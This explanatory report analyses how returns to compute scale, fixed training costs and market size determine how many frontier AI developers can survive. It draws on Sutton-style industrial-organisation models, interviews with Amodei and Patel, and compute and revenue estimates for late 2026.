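# How the number of frontier AI developers depends on returns to scale

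## Frontier developers, returns to scale and how many developers there are now

A frontier developer is an organisation whose best artificial intelligence (AI) model is at or near the most capable in the world. In late 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, meet that definition on most measures. Meta, SpaceXAI and several Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI and Alibaba, meet it on some. Training and running such models takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, which is counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication). The number of organisations that can stay near the top therefore depends largely on returns to scale, meaning how much more capability, or value to buyers, a developer gets from a given increase in compute. That number matters to governments because it determines how many companies a rule has to cover and how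 many parties would have to sign a safety agreement.

### How developers make and sell a model

The leading models are neural networks, which are large webs of simple calculations. A developer sets the strengths of the connections, called weights, by training the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's life into stages. The three that matter most for compute are pretraining, post-training and inference.

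Pretraining produces the base model. The developer trains a network to predict vast amounts of text and other data, adjusting its weights to reduce its errors, and the network learns facts and languages in the process. A run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's late-2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the run used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer pays for pretraining before the model has any customers, and the cost doesn't depend on how well the model sells.

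Post-training turns the base model into something people will pay for. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process rewards the good attempts. Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive. Its share of the compute has grown, partly because every attempt requires running the model. Transformer reported in late 2025 that the cost of post-training was becoming comparable to that of pretraining.

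Inference is running the finished model. Each answer takes compute, so the developer's costs rise with use. Developers sell access by subscription or by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Google, for example, charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for its Gemini 4 Neon model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

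Using more compute at inference also makes models more capable. Most leading models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and customers can often choose how much of this work to pay for. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tests at its lowest and highest effort settings. The score rose from 35 to 58, and the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04.

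All of these uses, and the experiments developers run to find better training methods, compete for the same chips. According to Transformer's article, OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, by one analyst's estimate, and a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up about half of them for three months. By another estimate, inference already used 44% of the company's compute. OpenAI did not attempt a pretraining run that large. GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 and relied more on post-training.

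### What more compute buys

For pretraining, researchers have fitted the relation between compute and performance with a short formula, a scaling law:

L = A·C^(−α) + L0

L is the model's loss, or average error in predicting text, and C is the compute used to train it. L0 is the error that would remain however much compute a developer used, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from real training runs. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses values from earlier work: A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7.

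Only the part of the error above L0 can shrink. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies this reducible error by 10^(−0.155) ≈ 0.70, a cut of about 30%. The reducible error is about 0.143 at 10^25 FLOP, 0.100 at 10^26 and 0.070 at 10^27. The second tenfold increase therefore reduces the error by less than the first, though it takes ten times as much additional compute. Over the whole hundredfold rise, total error falls 4%, from 1.84 to 1.77. Halving the reducible error takes nearly ninety times the compute. With an older estimate of α, 0.057, a tenfold increase cuts the reducible error by only about 12%.

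A 4% drop in loss may still be worth a great deal, because people don't buy models for their loss. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and quote losses of 5.16 for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 4.36 for GPT-3, a small difference for models a full generation apart. They also fit scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, to an S-shaped curve in the loss. As the loss falls, scores rise slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all, so the same small drop in loss can raise the score a lot or hardly at all depending on where the model is on the curve.

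The apparent gap between developers also depends on the measure. On an exam scored out of 100, a leader near the maximum has little room to improve, so followers catch up even if the gap in their models' underlying ability is not shrinking. The length of task that a model can complete has no upper limit, so *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats it as an unbounded measure. A gap that closes on the exam may stay open, or widen, on task length.

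The discussion so far concerns capability gained per unit of compute, but economists also talk about economies of scale, meaning that average cost falls as output grows. As an invented example, suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $2 of computing for every task it performs. A developer that sells 100 million tasks has to earn $12 per task to cover its costs, while one that sells a billion has to earn $3. This difference doesn't depend on α. In a 2026 policy brief on competition, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists economies of scale in both training and inference among the features of the market for large AI models.

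The two effects can push the number of developers in opposite directions. When capability returns diminish, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute may build a model nearly as good. If it also has a tenth of the customers, it still pays far more per task sold, and it may go out of business even though its product is nearly equal.

### Why the count depends on the definition

The narrowest way to count frontier developers is to include only those at the top of a ranking. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, which weights office-type knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning equally. On 18 November 2026, three companies held its top three places: Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google with Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 61. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)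 reported the order of the top two a day earlier.

Google had been among them for three weeks. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) noted that Google's best model ranked tenth at the start of September. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, which predates the Gemini 4 models, said that Google's laboratory DeepMind was no longer at the frontier and put its odds of returning at zero. On 27 October Anthropic and OpenAI still held the top five places, with Google eight points behind the leader. The next day Google took first place with Gemini 4 Carbon, a model then open only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A single release can therefore change the number of leading developers.

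A fixed passing score does not solve the problem, because the tests change. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) counted six companies with a model above 50 points in mid-July, up from two in early June, and noted that one or two companies at a time had held the top for most of the period since late 2022. In the ranking of 27 October, the number above 50 was back to two, because Artificial Analysis had replaced several of its tests with harder ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 60 in July and 50 on the September version of the tests. The October revision also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, or soon will be able to) from 3 points to 12.

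The composite also hides differences in which company leads each test. At the October revision, five companies had the best model on at least one of the nine tests: Anthropic on four, OpenAI on two, and Google, Meta and Moonshot on one each.

Ordinary users rank the models differently again. Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, converts the votes into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the results, had Google in the first three places on 23 November, Meta fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 only seventh. Moonshot's best model was 22nd but only 39 points below the top, which under the standard Elo formula means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. In March, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI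 within 25 points of each other, with Alibaba and DeepSeek next. Votes reflect taste as well as ability, and many everyday questions are too easy to separate strong models, so close Arena scores are weak evidence that the developers are equally capable on hard work.

More companies count as frontier developers when the frontier takes price into account. The OECD's brief defines an "economic frontier" as the best performance available at each price. In its latest count, eight developers had a model on this frontier, compared with two developers three years earlier, and a model typically stayed there for only a few months. A cheap model of middling ability can qualify, so the eight are not all competing to have the world's most capable model. The brief also counts all developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding. Their number rose from 9 in January 2024 to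 47 in April 2026, while the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453.

Counting by compute gives yet another figure. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models from twelve organisations that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The organisations included the oil company Aramco and the start-up Inflection as well as OpenAI and Google, so using that much compute was not enough to make a developer one of the leaders.

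### Three counts and three scenarios

Three of these ideas are worth keeping apart, because they answer different questions.

*Leaders* are the developers whose best models hold the top places on a named measure on a named date. On the Intelligence Index in November 2026 there were three. A gap in scores partly justifies the cutoff at three. When Google reached 59 in late October, no company outside the three had scored above 50 on that version of the index.

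*Developers within a stated number of months of the leaders* are those that have already matched what the leaders could do that many months ago. The group includes the leaders and grows with the number of months. Measuring the gap in months is better than measuring it in points because months are easier to compare when the tests change, though the result still depends on the measure of capability. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, so a three-month limit could exclude developers that a six-month limit would include.

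*Organisations that could afford to enter* are those with the money to build a leading model and bring it to market, whether or not they have tried. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to the OECD's brief, and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Any of them could pay for many attempts. This count is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on budgets and intentions, and because an organisation with enough money may still fail to build a leading model. Thinking Machines, an American start-up that has trained and released its own models, scored 25 to 26 on the Intelligence Index in October 2026, when the top five models scored between 54 and 58, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

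Each of these counts depends on returns to scale. If larger training budgets keep producing clearly better models, the cost of staying among the leaders keeps rising. If scaling slows, followers get closer to the leaders in capability, but they still have to cover their costs while competing with the largest sellers, whose costs are lowest. Spending may also shift from training models to running them. A developer's position would then depend less on the largest training run it can finance and more on how much inference compute it can supply, and at what price.

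## How fixed costs and market size limit the number of developers

A developer has to earn enough on the tasks it sells to cover what it already spent on training. The number of developers that can do this depends on how much buyers spend, how hard sellers compete on price, and whether competition also drives up the cost of training. The economist John Sutton connected these factors in a short algebraic model in *Sunk costs and market structure* (1991). He built it for industries such as those that advertise heavily, but the reasoning applies wherever firms spend money up front to make a product more attractive.

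### When the fixed cost is given

Suppose N identical firms sell the same product, and buyers spend a total of S a year on it whatever the price. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price adjusts until everything sells. This model, called Cournot competition, suits AI reasonably well because developers commit to chips and data centres before they know what demand will be.

A firm that makes 1/N of the output and expands by 1% raises total output by 1/N of 1%, and the price falls by the same proportion. Expanding therefore pays only while the firm's margin (the part of the price left after running costs) is larger than 1/N of the price. All the firms expand until the margin has shrunk to exactly that. Each firm then has sales of S/N and keeps 1/N of them:

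gross profit per firm = S/N²

The firm pays its fixed cost, F, out of this. New firms enter as long as S/N² is larger than F, so the number settles at

N = √(S/F)

which is how Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, restate Sutton's result. Take sales of $200 billion a year and a fixed cost of $10 billion a year. The formula gives 4.5, so the market supports four firms. Each earns $12.5 billion and has $2.5 billion left after its fixed cost. With a fifth firm, each would earn $8 billion and lose $2 billion. Doubling the number of firms takes four times the sales, because every entrant both takes customers and lowers the margin.

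### When developers choose how much to spend

A developer that spends $10 billion on training does so because a better model wins customers, and its rivals respond by spending more too. Economists call such spending an endogenous sunk cost because the firm chooses the amount in order to beat its rivals on quality, and it can't get the money back.

Sutton's model handles this by giving each product a quality, u. Buyers pick whichever product offers the most quality per dollar, so a product twice as good can command twice the price. Reaching quality u costs F = u^β, where β is a constant that measures how steeply the cost climbs. A firm whose quality is v times that of its rivals earns a gross profit of

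S × [1 − 1/(1/(N − 1) + v)]²

which comes to S/N² when v is 1, as before. Two conditions then fix the number of firms. First, no firm can gain by improving its product a little. A 1% rise in quality adds 1% of 2S(N − 1)²/N³ to gross profit and costs 1% of βF, so these two amounts must be equal. Second, entry continues until gross profit only just covers the fixed cost, so F = S/N². Putting the second condition into the first gives

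N + 1/N − 2 = β/2

The number of firms does not depend on market size. When sales grow tenfold, each firm spends ten times as much on quality, so no new firm can enter profitably.

| β | Effect on quality of spending ten times as much | Number of firms (N) | Spending on quality as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 3.2 | 2.6 | 38% |
| 4 | × 1.8 | 3.7 | 27% |
| 10 | × 1.3 | 6.9 | 15% |

When β is high, returns to scale diminish quickly, which leaves room for more developers. At β = 10, a developer that spends ten times as much as its rivals gets a product only about 26% better. Firms therefore spend a smaller share of their revenue on improving their products, and the revenue they don't spend this way can support additional firms.

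When β = 4, three firms in a $200 billion market would each earn $22.2 billion before spending $14.8 billion on quality. With a fourth firm, each would earn $12.5 billion but still spend about $14.1 billion to keep up, and so lose money. In a $2 trillion market, all these figures are ten times larger, so the fourth firm still loses money. If the fixed cost had stayed at $10 billion, the larger market would have supported fourteen firms.

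The value of β for AI is hard to pin down because it depends on what buyers will pay rather than on test scores. The scaling law suggests a rough range. Suppose a model's value to buyers doubled whenever the reducible part of its prediction error halved. The exponent of 0.155 that Gundlach and colleagues use would then give a β of about 6.5 and room for five firms, while the older estimate of 0.057 would leave room for ten. If halving the error quadrupled the model's value, the exponent of 0.155 would leave room for only three. These calculations treat compute as the whole fixed cost and are not a forecast, but they show that the number of firms depends as much on how buyers value a better model as on the scaling law.

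Market size can still affect the number of firms. In Sutton's fuller model, firms also pay a set-up cost that doesn't depend on quality. While the market is small, they pay only this cost, and the number of firms grows with sales. Once the market passes a critical size, firms start to compete on quality. With the values in Ford and Stern's example, the number of firms peaks just above three, then falls gradually towards 2.6 as the market grows further. Ford and Stern also find that buyers gain from this competition, because quality rises faster than price.

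*Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) analyzes a simpler model by the economist Richard Schmalensee, in which the price is fixed and firms compete by advertising. Each firm's market share is proportional to its advertising spending raised to a power, γ. When γ is 1.5, no more than three firms can survive however large the market grows, and when it is 1.25, no more than five. When γ is 1 or less, the number of firms rises with sales without limit. The ceiling on the number of developers thus depends on buyers responding strongly to what the extra spending produces.

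### High fixed costs and fierce competition

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that AI's costs tend to concentrate the market. One reason is economies of scale. Another is that a single base model can edit text, check computer code and plan a holiday, so its developer can spread the cost of pretraining over many markets as well as many customers. Talent and data also favour large firms, because researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of compute, and technology companies with popular websites and apps own data that nobody else can train on.

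The fixed cost has also risen, as Sutton's model predicts. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years, and that the compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. Developers could have spent less by training models only as good as the previous year's, but they spent more because buyers and investors compared their models with the newest ones.

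Yet Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition in the market itself. In the first draft of their paper, in September 2023, they described GPT-4 as having a clear technical lead. Fourteen months later, sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4 on the voting leaderboard now called Arena. Voters would have preferred the top developer's best model to the fourth developer's only 58% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

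Sales were much less evenly spread than ability. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, together took 69% of spending on generative AI. The formulas above don't account for this because they assume equal firms.

### Amodei's case for three or four firms

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive told Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AI to have about as many large providers as cloud computing, which has "three, maybe four". His reason was the cost of entry. Someone who puts $100 billion into a new company is also betting that it can match skills its rivals have spent years building. Even if it can, its arrival lowers everyone's margins, including its own. Entry stops in the same way in the Cournot model, which Amodei mentioned.

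Amodei also explained why developers wouldn't spend all their profits on training. In his invented example, a developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on inference. Inference brings in $150 billion of revenue, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. The developer could move another $20 billion of compute into training, which would increase training compute to 1.4 times its original level. But capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so this would add only about half as much capability as a doubling would. Amodei thought the developer might gain more by spending the money on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

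Logarithmic returns can explain why training takes only part of the budget, but they don't by themselves imply that the market will have three or four firms. That number depends on how buyers value each step in capability. If each step adds the same dollar amount to a model's value, β rises as budgets grow, and the number of firms rises slowly with market size. If each step multiplies the value by the same factor, β stays constant and the number of firms doesn't depend on market size. In Sutton's model, a market has three or four firms when β is between about 2.7 and 6.4. Spending ten times as much would then raise what buyers will pay by between 43% and 137%, which is a plausible but wide range.

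The profits in Amodei's example are harder to reconcile with the Cournot model. Three equal Cournot firms would keep a third of their revenue after running costs, but the developer in his example keeps two thirds. At a margin of one third, the developer's $50 billion of inference would bring in $75 billion, and it would lose $25 billion after paying for training. The industry he describes is profitable only if competition is weaker than in the Cournot model. Amodei gave a reason to expect weaker competition when he said that models differ more than cloud services do, both in style and in the kinds of work they do well.

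Patel objected that there were already three leading firms and none was making a profit. Amodei answered that each model was profitable even though the company was losing money. A model might cost $1 billion to train and bring in $4 billion the next year, with $1 billion of running costs, for a profit of $2 billion. In the same year, the developer would be spending $10 billion on the next model. He expected developers to become profitable once training budgets stopped growing so quickly. Patel pointed out that a developer that stopped training would keep its margins for only a couple of months. Sutton's model partly supports both arguments. Spending on quality grows in step with sales, so budgets level off when the market does, but a firm that stopped raising its budget before its rivals did would fall behind.

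Anthropic was about to raise money based on the prospect of such profits, so Amodei had a stake in the forecast. But he did say it could prove wrong if AI systems become able to build new models themselves, because the skills that keep entrants out might then become available to everyone.

### Whether models become a commodity

In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur expect much less profit from selling access to models. Their starting point is Bertrand competition, in which firms set prices and buyers choose the cheapest. If two firms sell the same thing at the same running cost, each gains by undercutting the other until the price equals that cost. They think AI is unusually close to this case. At least three companies have kept up with the frontier, their training costs are similar, they can all serve the whole world, and customers can switch easily using software that routes requests between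 providers. Cheaper models just below the frontier also make it hard for the leaders to jointly keep prices high.

Companies with thin margins could not sell enough to recover their investment in AI infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in it by the early 2030s. To recover that over five years at a net margin of 5%, they would need $16–32 trillion of revenue a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's current annual output.

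A commodity market tends to have room for few developers. If the price only covers the running cost, nothing is left to pay for training, and in the pure Bertrand case a second developer with an identical model could never recover its fixed cost. Polo notes that, in general, tougher competition means fewer firms for a given entry cost. So if Narayanan and Kapur are right about the price, several frontier developers can survive only by earning money from something other than raw access to a model.

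Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to do this by selling finished products that customers will find much harder to replace, such as coding assistants and AI "digital workers" that learn how a company operates. They also read Amodei's favourite comparison differently. They argue that cloud providers escaped thin margins by locking customers in, with charges for moving data out and contracts that commit customers to a level of spending. High entry costs alone didn't protect airlines from thin margins, and their net margins are typically 2–4%.

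The evidence on prices is mixed. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra reported that many observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their running costs. By early 2026, Amodei was describing the industry's gross margins as very positive. Narayanan and Kapur attribute such pricing power to a temporary shortage of computing capacity, which they say new data centres will relieve. They may be right, but their argument also depends on models being interchangeable. Frontier models aren't quite interchangeable, since different companies lead different tests in the Artificial Analysis index. The argument is more convincing just below the frontier, where customers can choose among many models that are good enough.

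### Goldstein and Salib on market power

Some legal scholars have gone further than Korinek and Vipra and warned that AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject this in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, pointing out that a fixed cost is only large or small relative to the market. By their figures, GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train, and OpenAI spent perhaps $5 billion a year running its models for users, while its expected revenue for 2025 was more than $13 billion. Even if OpenAI's customers were the entire market, there would be room for three firms under the formula √(S/F).

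The $1 billion figure leaves out a lot, including failed runs, experiments and salaries. A fixed cost of $4 billion would leave room for only one firm in the same market. The bigger problem is that Goldstein and Salib compare today's training cost with today's demand. If developers raise their budgets as demand grows, demand may not necessarily rise relative to cost, and Sutton's ceiling on the number of firms applies however large the market becomes.

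Goldstein and Salib's argument about followers is stronger. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, which makes last year's frontier about a third as expensive to reach. Diminishing returns to compute also help followers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending a little over $5 million to train its V3 model, which easily outperformed GPT-4. GPT-4 had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure excludes the cost of the research behind the model, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's does too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about the same sum.

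When following the leaders costs less, more developers can stay within six or twelve months of them. This doesn't make leading any cheaper, and it gives leaders less time to earn back their spending. Goldstein and Salib think this is roughly how things should be. Drawing on the work of the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, they argue that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to keep improving but earn enough to make improvement worthwhile. A handful of leaders with a few months of high profits might be close to that point, so Goldstein and Salib advise governments not to regulate prices or break up the industry for now.

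They also describe a future that fits badly with this. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045, but competition holds their profits to about 1% of revenue because they can charge little more than the cost of running their models. Four equal Cournot firms would keep 25% of their revenue before fixed costs. A 1% margin would leave each company only about $100 billion a year to pay for new models, and it is not obvious that all four would keep developing them.

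### Where the model fits badly

All these calculations assume that a firm leaves the market when its sales no longer cover its costs, but several kinds of frontier developer can keep operating at a loss.

A government may pay for a developer because it wants one in its own country. In the $200 billion market with a $10 billion fixed cost, five firms would each lose $2 billion a year, so a subsidy of that size would keep the fifth in business. But unless the other four have backers of their own, one of them may leave, and the subsidy will have changed which four firms remain without raising their number. Goldstein and Salib doubt that state-backed entrants would do well, since private money is already plentiful and the scarce input is skilled people.

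Private investors can also cover losses for years if they expect the market to grow. Korinek and Vipra put worldwide sales of generative AI at $3 billion in 2023. With Gemini Ultra's $130 million as the fixed cost, √(S/F) gives fewer than five firms, yet sixteen developers had passed GPT-4 by late 2024. Some of the difference comes from the falling cost of catching up. Investors' expectations of future sales could explain the rest. A market that investors expect to reach $800 billion has room for eight developers with fixed costs of $10 billion each. If sales stop at $200 billion, half of them will have to close, merge or find another source of money.

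Some developers belong to companies that earn their money from other products. Meta, which earns its money from advertising, gave away its Llama models. Korinek and Vipra explain that this cost Meta little, because it wasn't selling access to models anyway, and that better tools helped the people who make content for its social networks. Google can likewise use a model to improve its search engine or office software. Such a company can justify training a model if it adds enough to the whole business, so it may keep training long after a company that sells only AI would have stopped.

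When a developer publishes a model's weights, any firm with suitable chips can sell access to the model, and competition pushes the price of that level of ability towards the running cost. A developer that keeps its weights private can then charge a premium only for what its model does better. If developers cannot change their fixed costs, the smaller pool of revenue supports fewer leaders. If they choose their spending, as in Sutton's quality race, they may instead cut their training budgets, leaving the number of leaders about the same. Open-weight releases also let companies that could never afford pretraining adapt a strong model and sell it, so the number of sellers can grow while the number of organisations training frontier models from scratch stays the same or falls.

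## If scaling continues: rising compute budgets and AI-assisted research

In Sutton's model, firms raise their spending on quality as fast as the market grows, and the AI market has grown quickly. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year by August. They cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, so the two companies take about half of it. Much of that revenue goes back into compute. You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for the compute used to produce better models.

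The loop depends on extra compute continuing to improve the models. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February that pretraining was still producing gains, and that reinforcement learning scores on a wide variety of tasks rose with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time added about the same number of points. If he is right, a developer that wants to stay among the leaders has to keep multiplying its budget.

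### What it costs to keep up

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for computing and the infrastructure behind it, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. OpenAI's has grown threefold a year from a larger base, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, a developer that matched its budget today and then grew its own by 70% a year would have 43% of Anthropic's budget after one year and 18% after two.

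These growth rates are in dollars, so they aren't directly comparable with the growth of the world's AI chip capacity, which Epoch AI put at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. At that rate, fourfold growth in spending buys 5.2 times the compute, and threefold growth buys 3.9 times. OpenAI's electricity use suggests a similar ratio, since the power capacity of its data centres tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its compute roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more per watt. In 2026 a dollar buys less compute than this trend implies, because the hourly price of a given chip has risen by about 30%. For anyone renting at current prices, that cancels a year of hardware improvement.

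The world's capacity may also be growing more slowly than it was. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, compared with the roughly sixfold growth Epoch AI measured in 2023. Sales add to an existing stock, which can grow faster than sales for a while and roughly tripled in 2025. On most of these figures, Anthropic and OpenAI are taking a rising share of the world's compute.

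Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022. The last column shows each estimate as a share of 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's rough figure for all AI compute then in operation.

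| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five together used about 38% of the world total of 16 million, if chips start work three months after they are sold. If they take six months, the total falls to 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The estimate for OpenAI is one of the firmer ones because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which Epoch AI converts into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. Google and Meta own far more chips than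 their AI laboratories use, and outsiders can only guess how the companies divide them between the laboratories and other uses.

Compute alone doesn't determine who leads. By these estimates, Meta's laboratory had 84% as much compute as Anthropic, but in November 2026 Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on the Intelligence Index and Meta wasn't in the top three.

### Who can still pay

Anthropic and OpenAI can pay for more compute because their revenue is growing about as fast as their costs and lenders expect that to continue. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing the programme. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom,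 which profits when more of these chips are used, guarantees $30 billion of this debt. The main guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also last in line for repayment. Google provides similar support for the data centres. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit on AI compute in the near term.

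A fall in revenue growth could stop them, because they owe the lease payments even if customers leave. You and Bye think the surge in 2026 might come from coding agents passing a threshold of usefulness, in which case growth could slow once most potential customers have them. Both companies also depend on cloud companies that sell competing models. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon, one of its investors, more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

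The large technology companies have the most compute. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth. But the value of the chips in other uses could keep these companies from using them to develop frontier models. Google devotes about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, and Meta needs chips to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. A company whose own models earn less can make more by renting its chips to a leader. SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone held about half the compute that xAI was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX can use the income to build more, but for now the deal gives a rival compute that xAI could have used.

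Chinese developers have less money and fewer chips than leading American ones. Six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Based on the August revenue figures, that is around $10 billion a year, or about what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter. Some of the firms could draw on profits from other businesses, but American export controls limit the chips they can buy. China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, including chips made there, and this share has to serve every Chinese user of AI. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

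Governments could pay for frontier AI development, at least for a while. Anthropic's bill of $40 billion a year is about 0.1% of American output, but it would be 1.2% of output in a country with an economy a tenth of the size. If the bill kept tripling or quadrupling annually, that share would reach 4–5% the following year. A state laboratory without customers could avoid most of the inference, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, but its research budget would still have to grow as fast as the leading developers'. It would also have to join the existing competition among developers for chips and experienced researchers.

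On these figures, about seven organisations outside government could plausibly afford to be among the leading developers over the next year or two: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. Fewer are likely to try, because several can profit from AI by selling compute to the others.

### Whether two companies will hold most of the compute by 2028

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the field to narrow further. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic would control most of the world's usable computing power by late 2028 (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*).

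He argues that the two companies can outbid everyone else. A megawatt of compute costs about $10–15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from one, so it can pay more than a company that earns less from the same chips. By his figures, the two companies are taking about 30% of the capacity added in 2026 and will take 40–50% in 2027. New chips do more per watt, so whoever gets the newest capacity has a larger share of the computing power than of the electricity.

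We can use his figures to work out what the claim requires. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028. Epoch AI's estimate of the world's chips implies about 20 gigawatts at the end of 2025, if the chips use as much power on average as OpenAI's. The two companies had about 3.3 gigawatts between them, including 1.4 for Anthropic, an estimate from an internal OpenAI memo.

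| Year | World adds (GW) | Two companies' share of additions | Two companies' total at year end (GW) | World total at year end (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 30% | 12 | 50 |
| 2027 | 50 | 45% | 35 | 100 |
| 2028 | 70 | 72% (needed for half) | 85 | 170 |

The 72% falls if each new gigawatt of capacity provides more compute than older ones. In Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, a gigawatt added in 2025 provided about 1.5 times as much compute as one added in 2024. If that improvement continues, the two companies would need about 59% of the capacity added in 2028 to hold half of the world's computing power. That is well above their 30% in 2026, but it would continue the rise that Patel expects in 2027.

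Paying for it would be difficult. With 59% of the additions, the two companies would be using about 76 gigawatts. At today's prices of $10–15 million per megawatt per year, that would cost between $760 billion and $1.1 trillion a year. If their combined revenue keeps tripling every year from its August level, it will be about $1.4 trillion a year at the end of 2028, enough to cover that cost. But Patel thinks that buying 70% of the world's compute would push the price to $25–50 million per megawatt, because anyone can already make money at today's prices by downloading an open-weight model and selling access to it. At $25 million, 76 gigawatts would cost $1.9 trillion a year. Long contracts signed at older prices would reduce the bill, but revenue would probably have to more than triple each year.

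Patel gave other reasons for doubt. Google, Meta and Amazon may not be willing to sell so much of their capacity, and regulation could delay the release of the best models and the revenue from them. His firm's record is also a reason for some caution, since SemiAnalysis had given Google no chance of returning to the frontier, and Google later returned.

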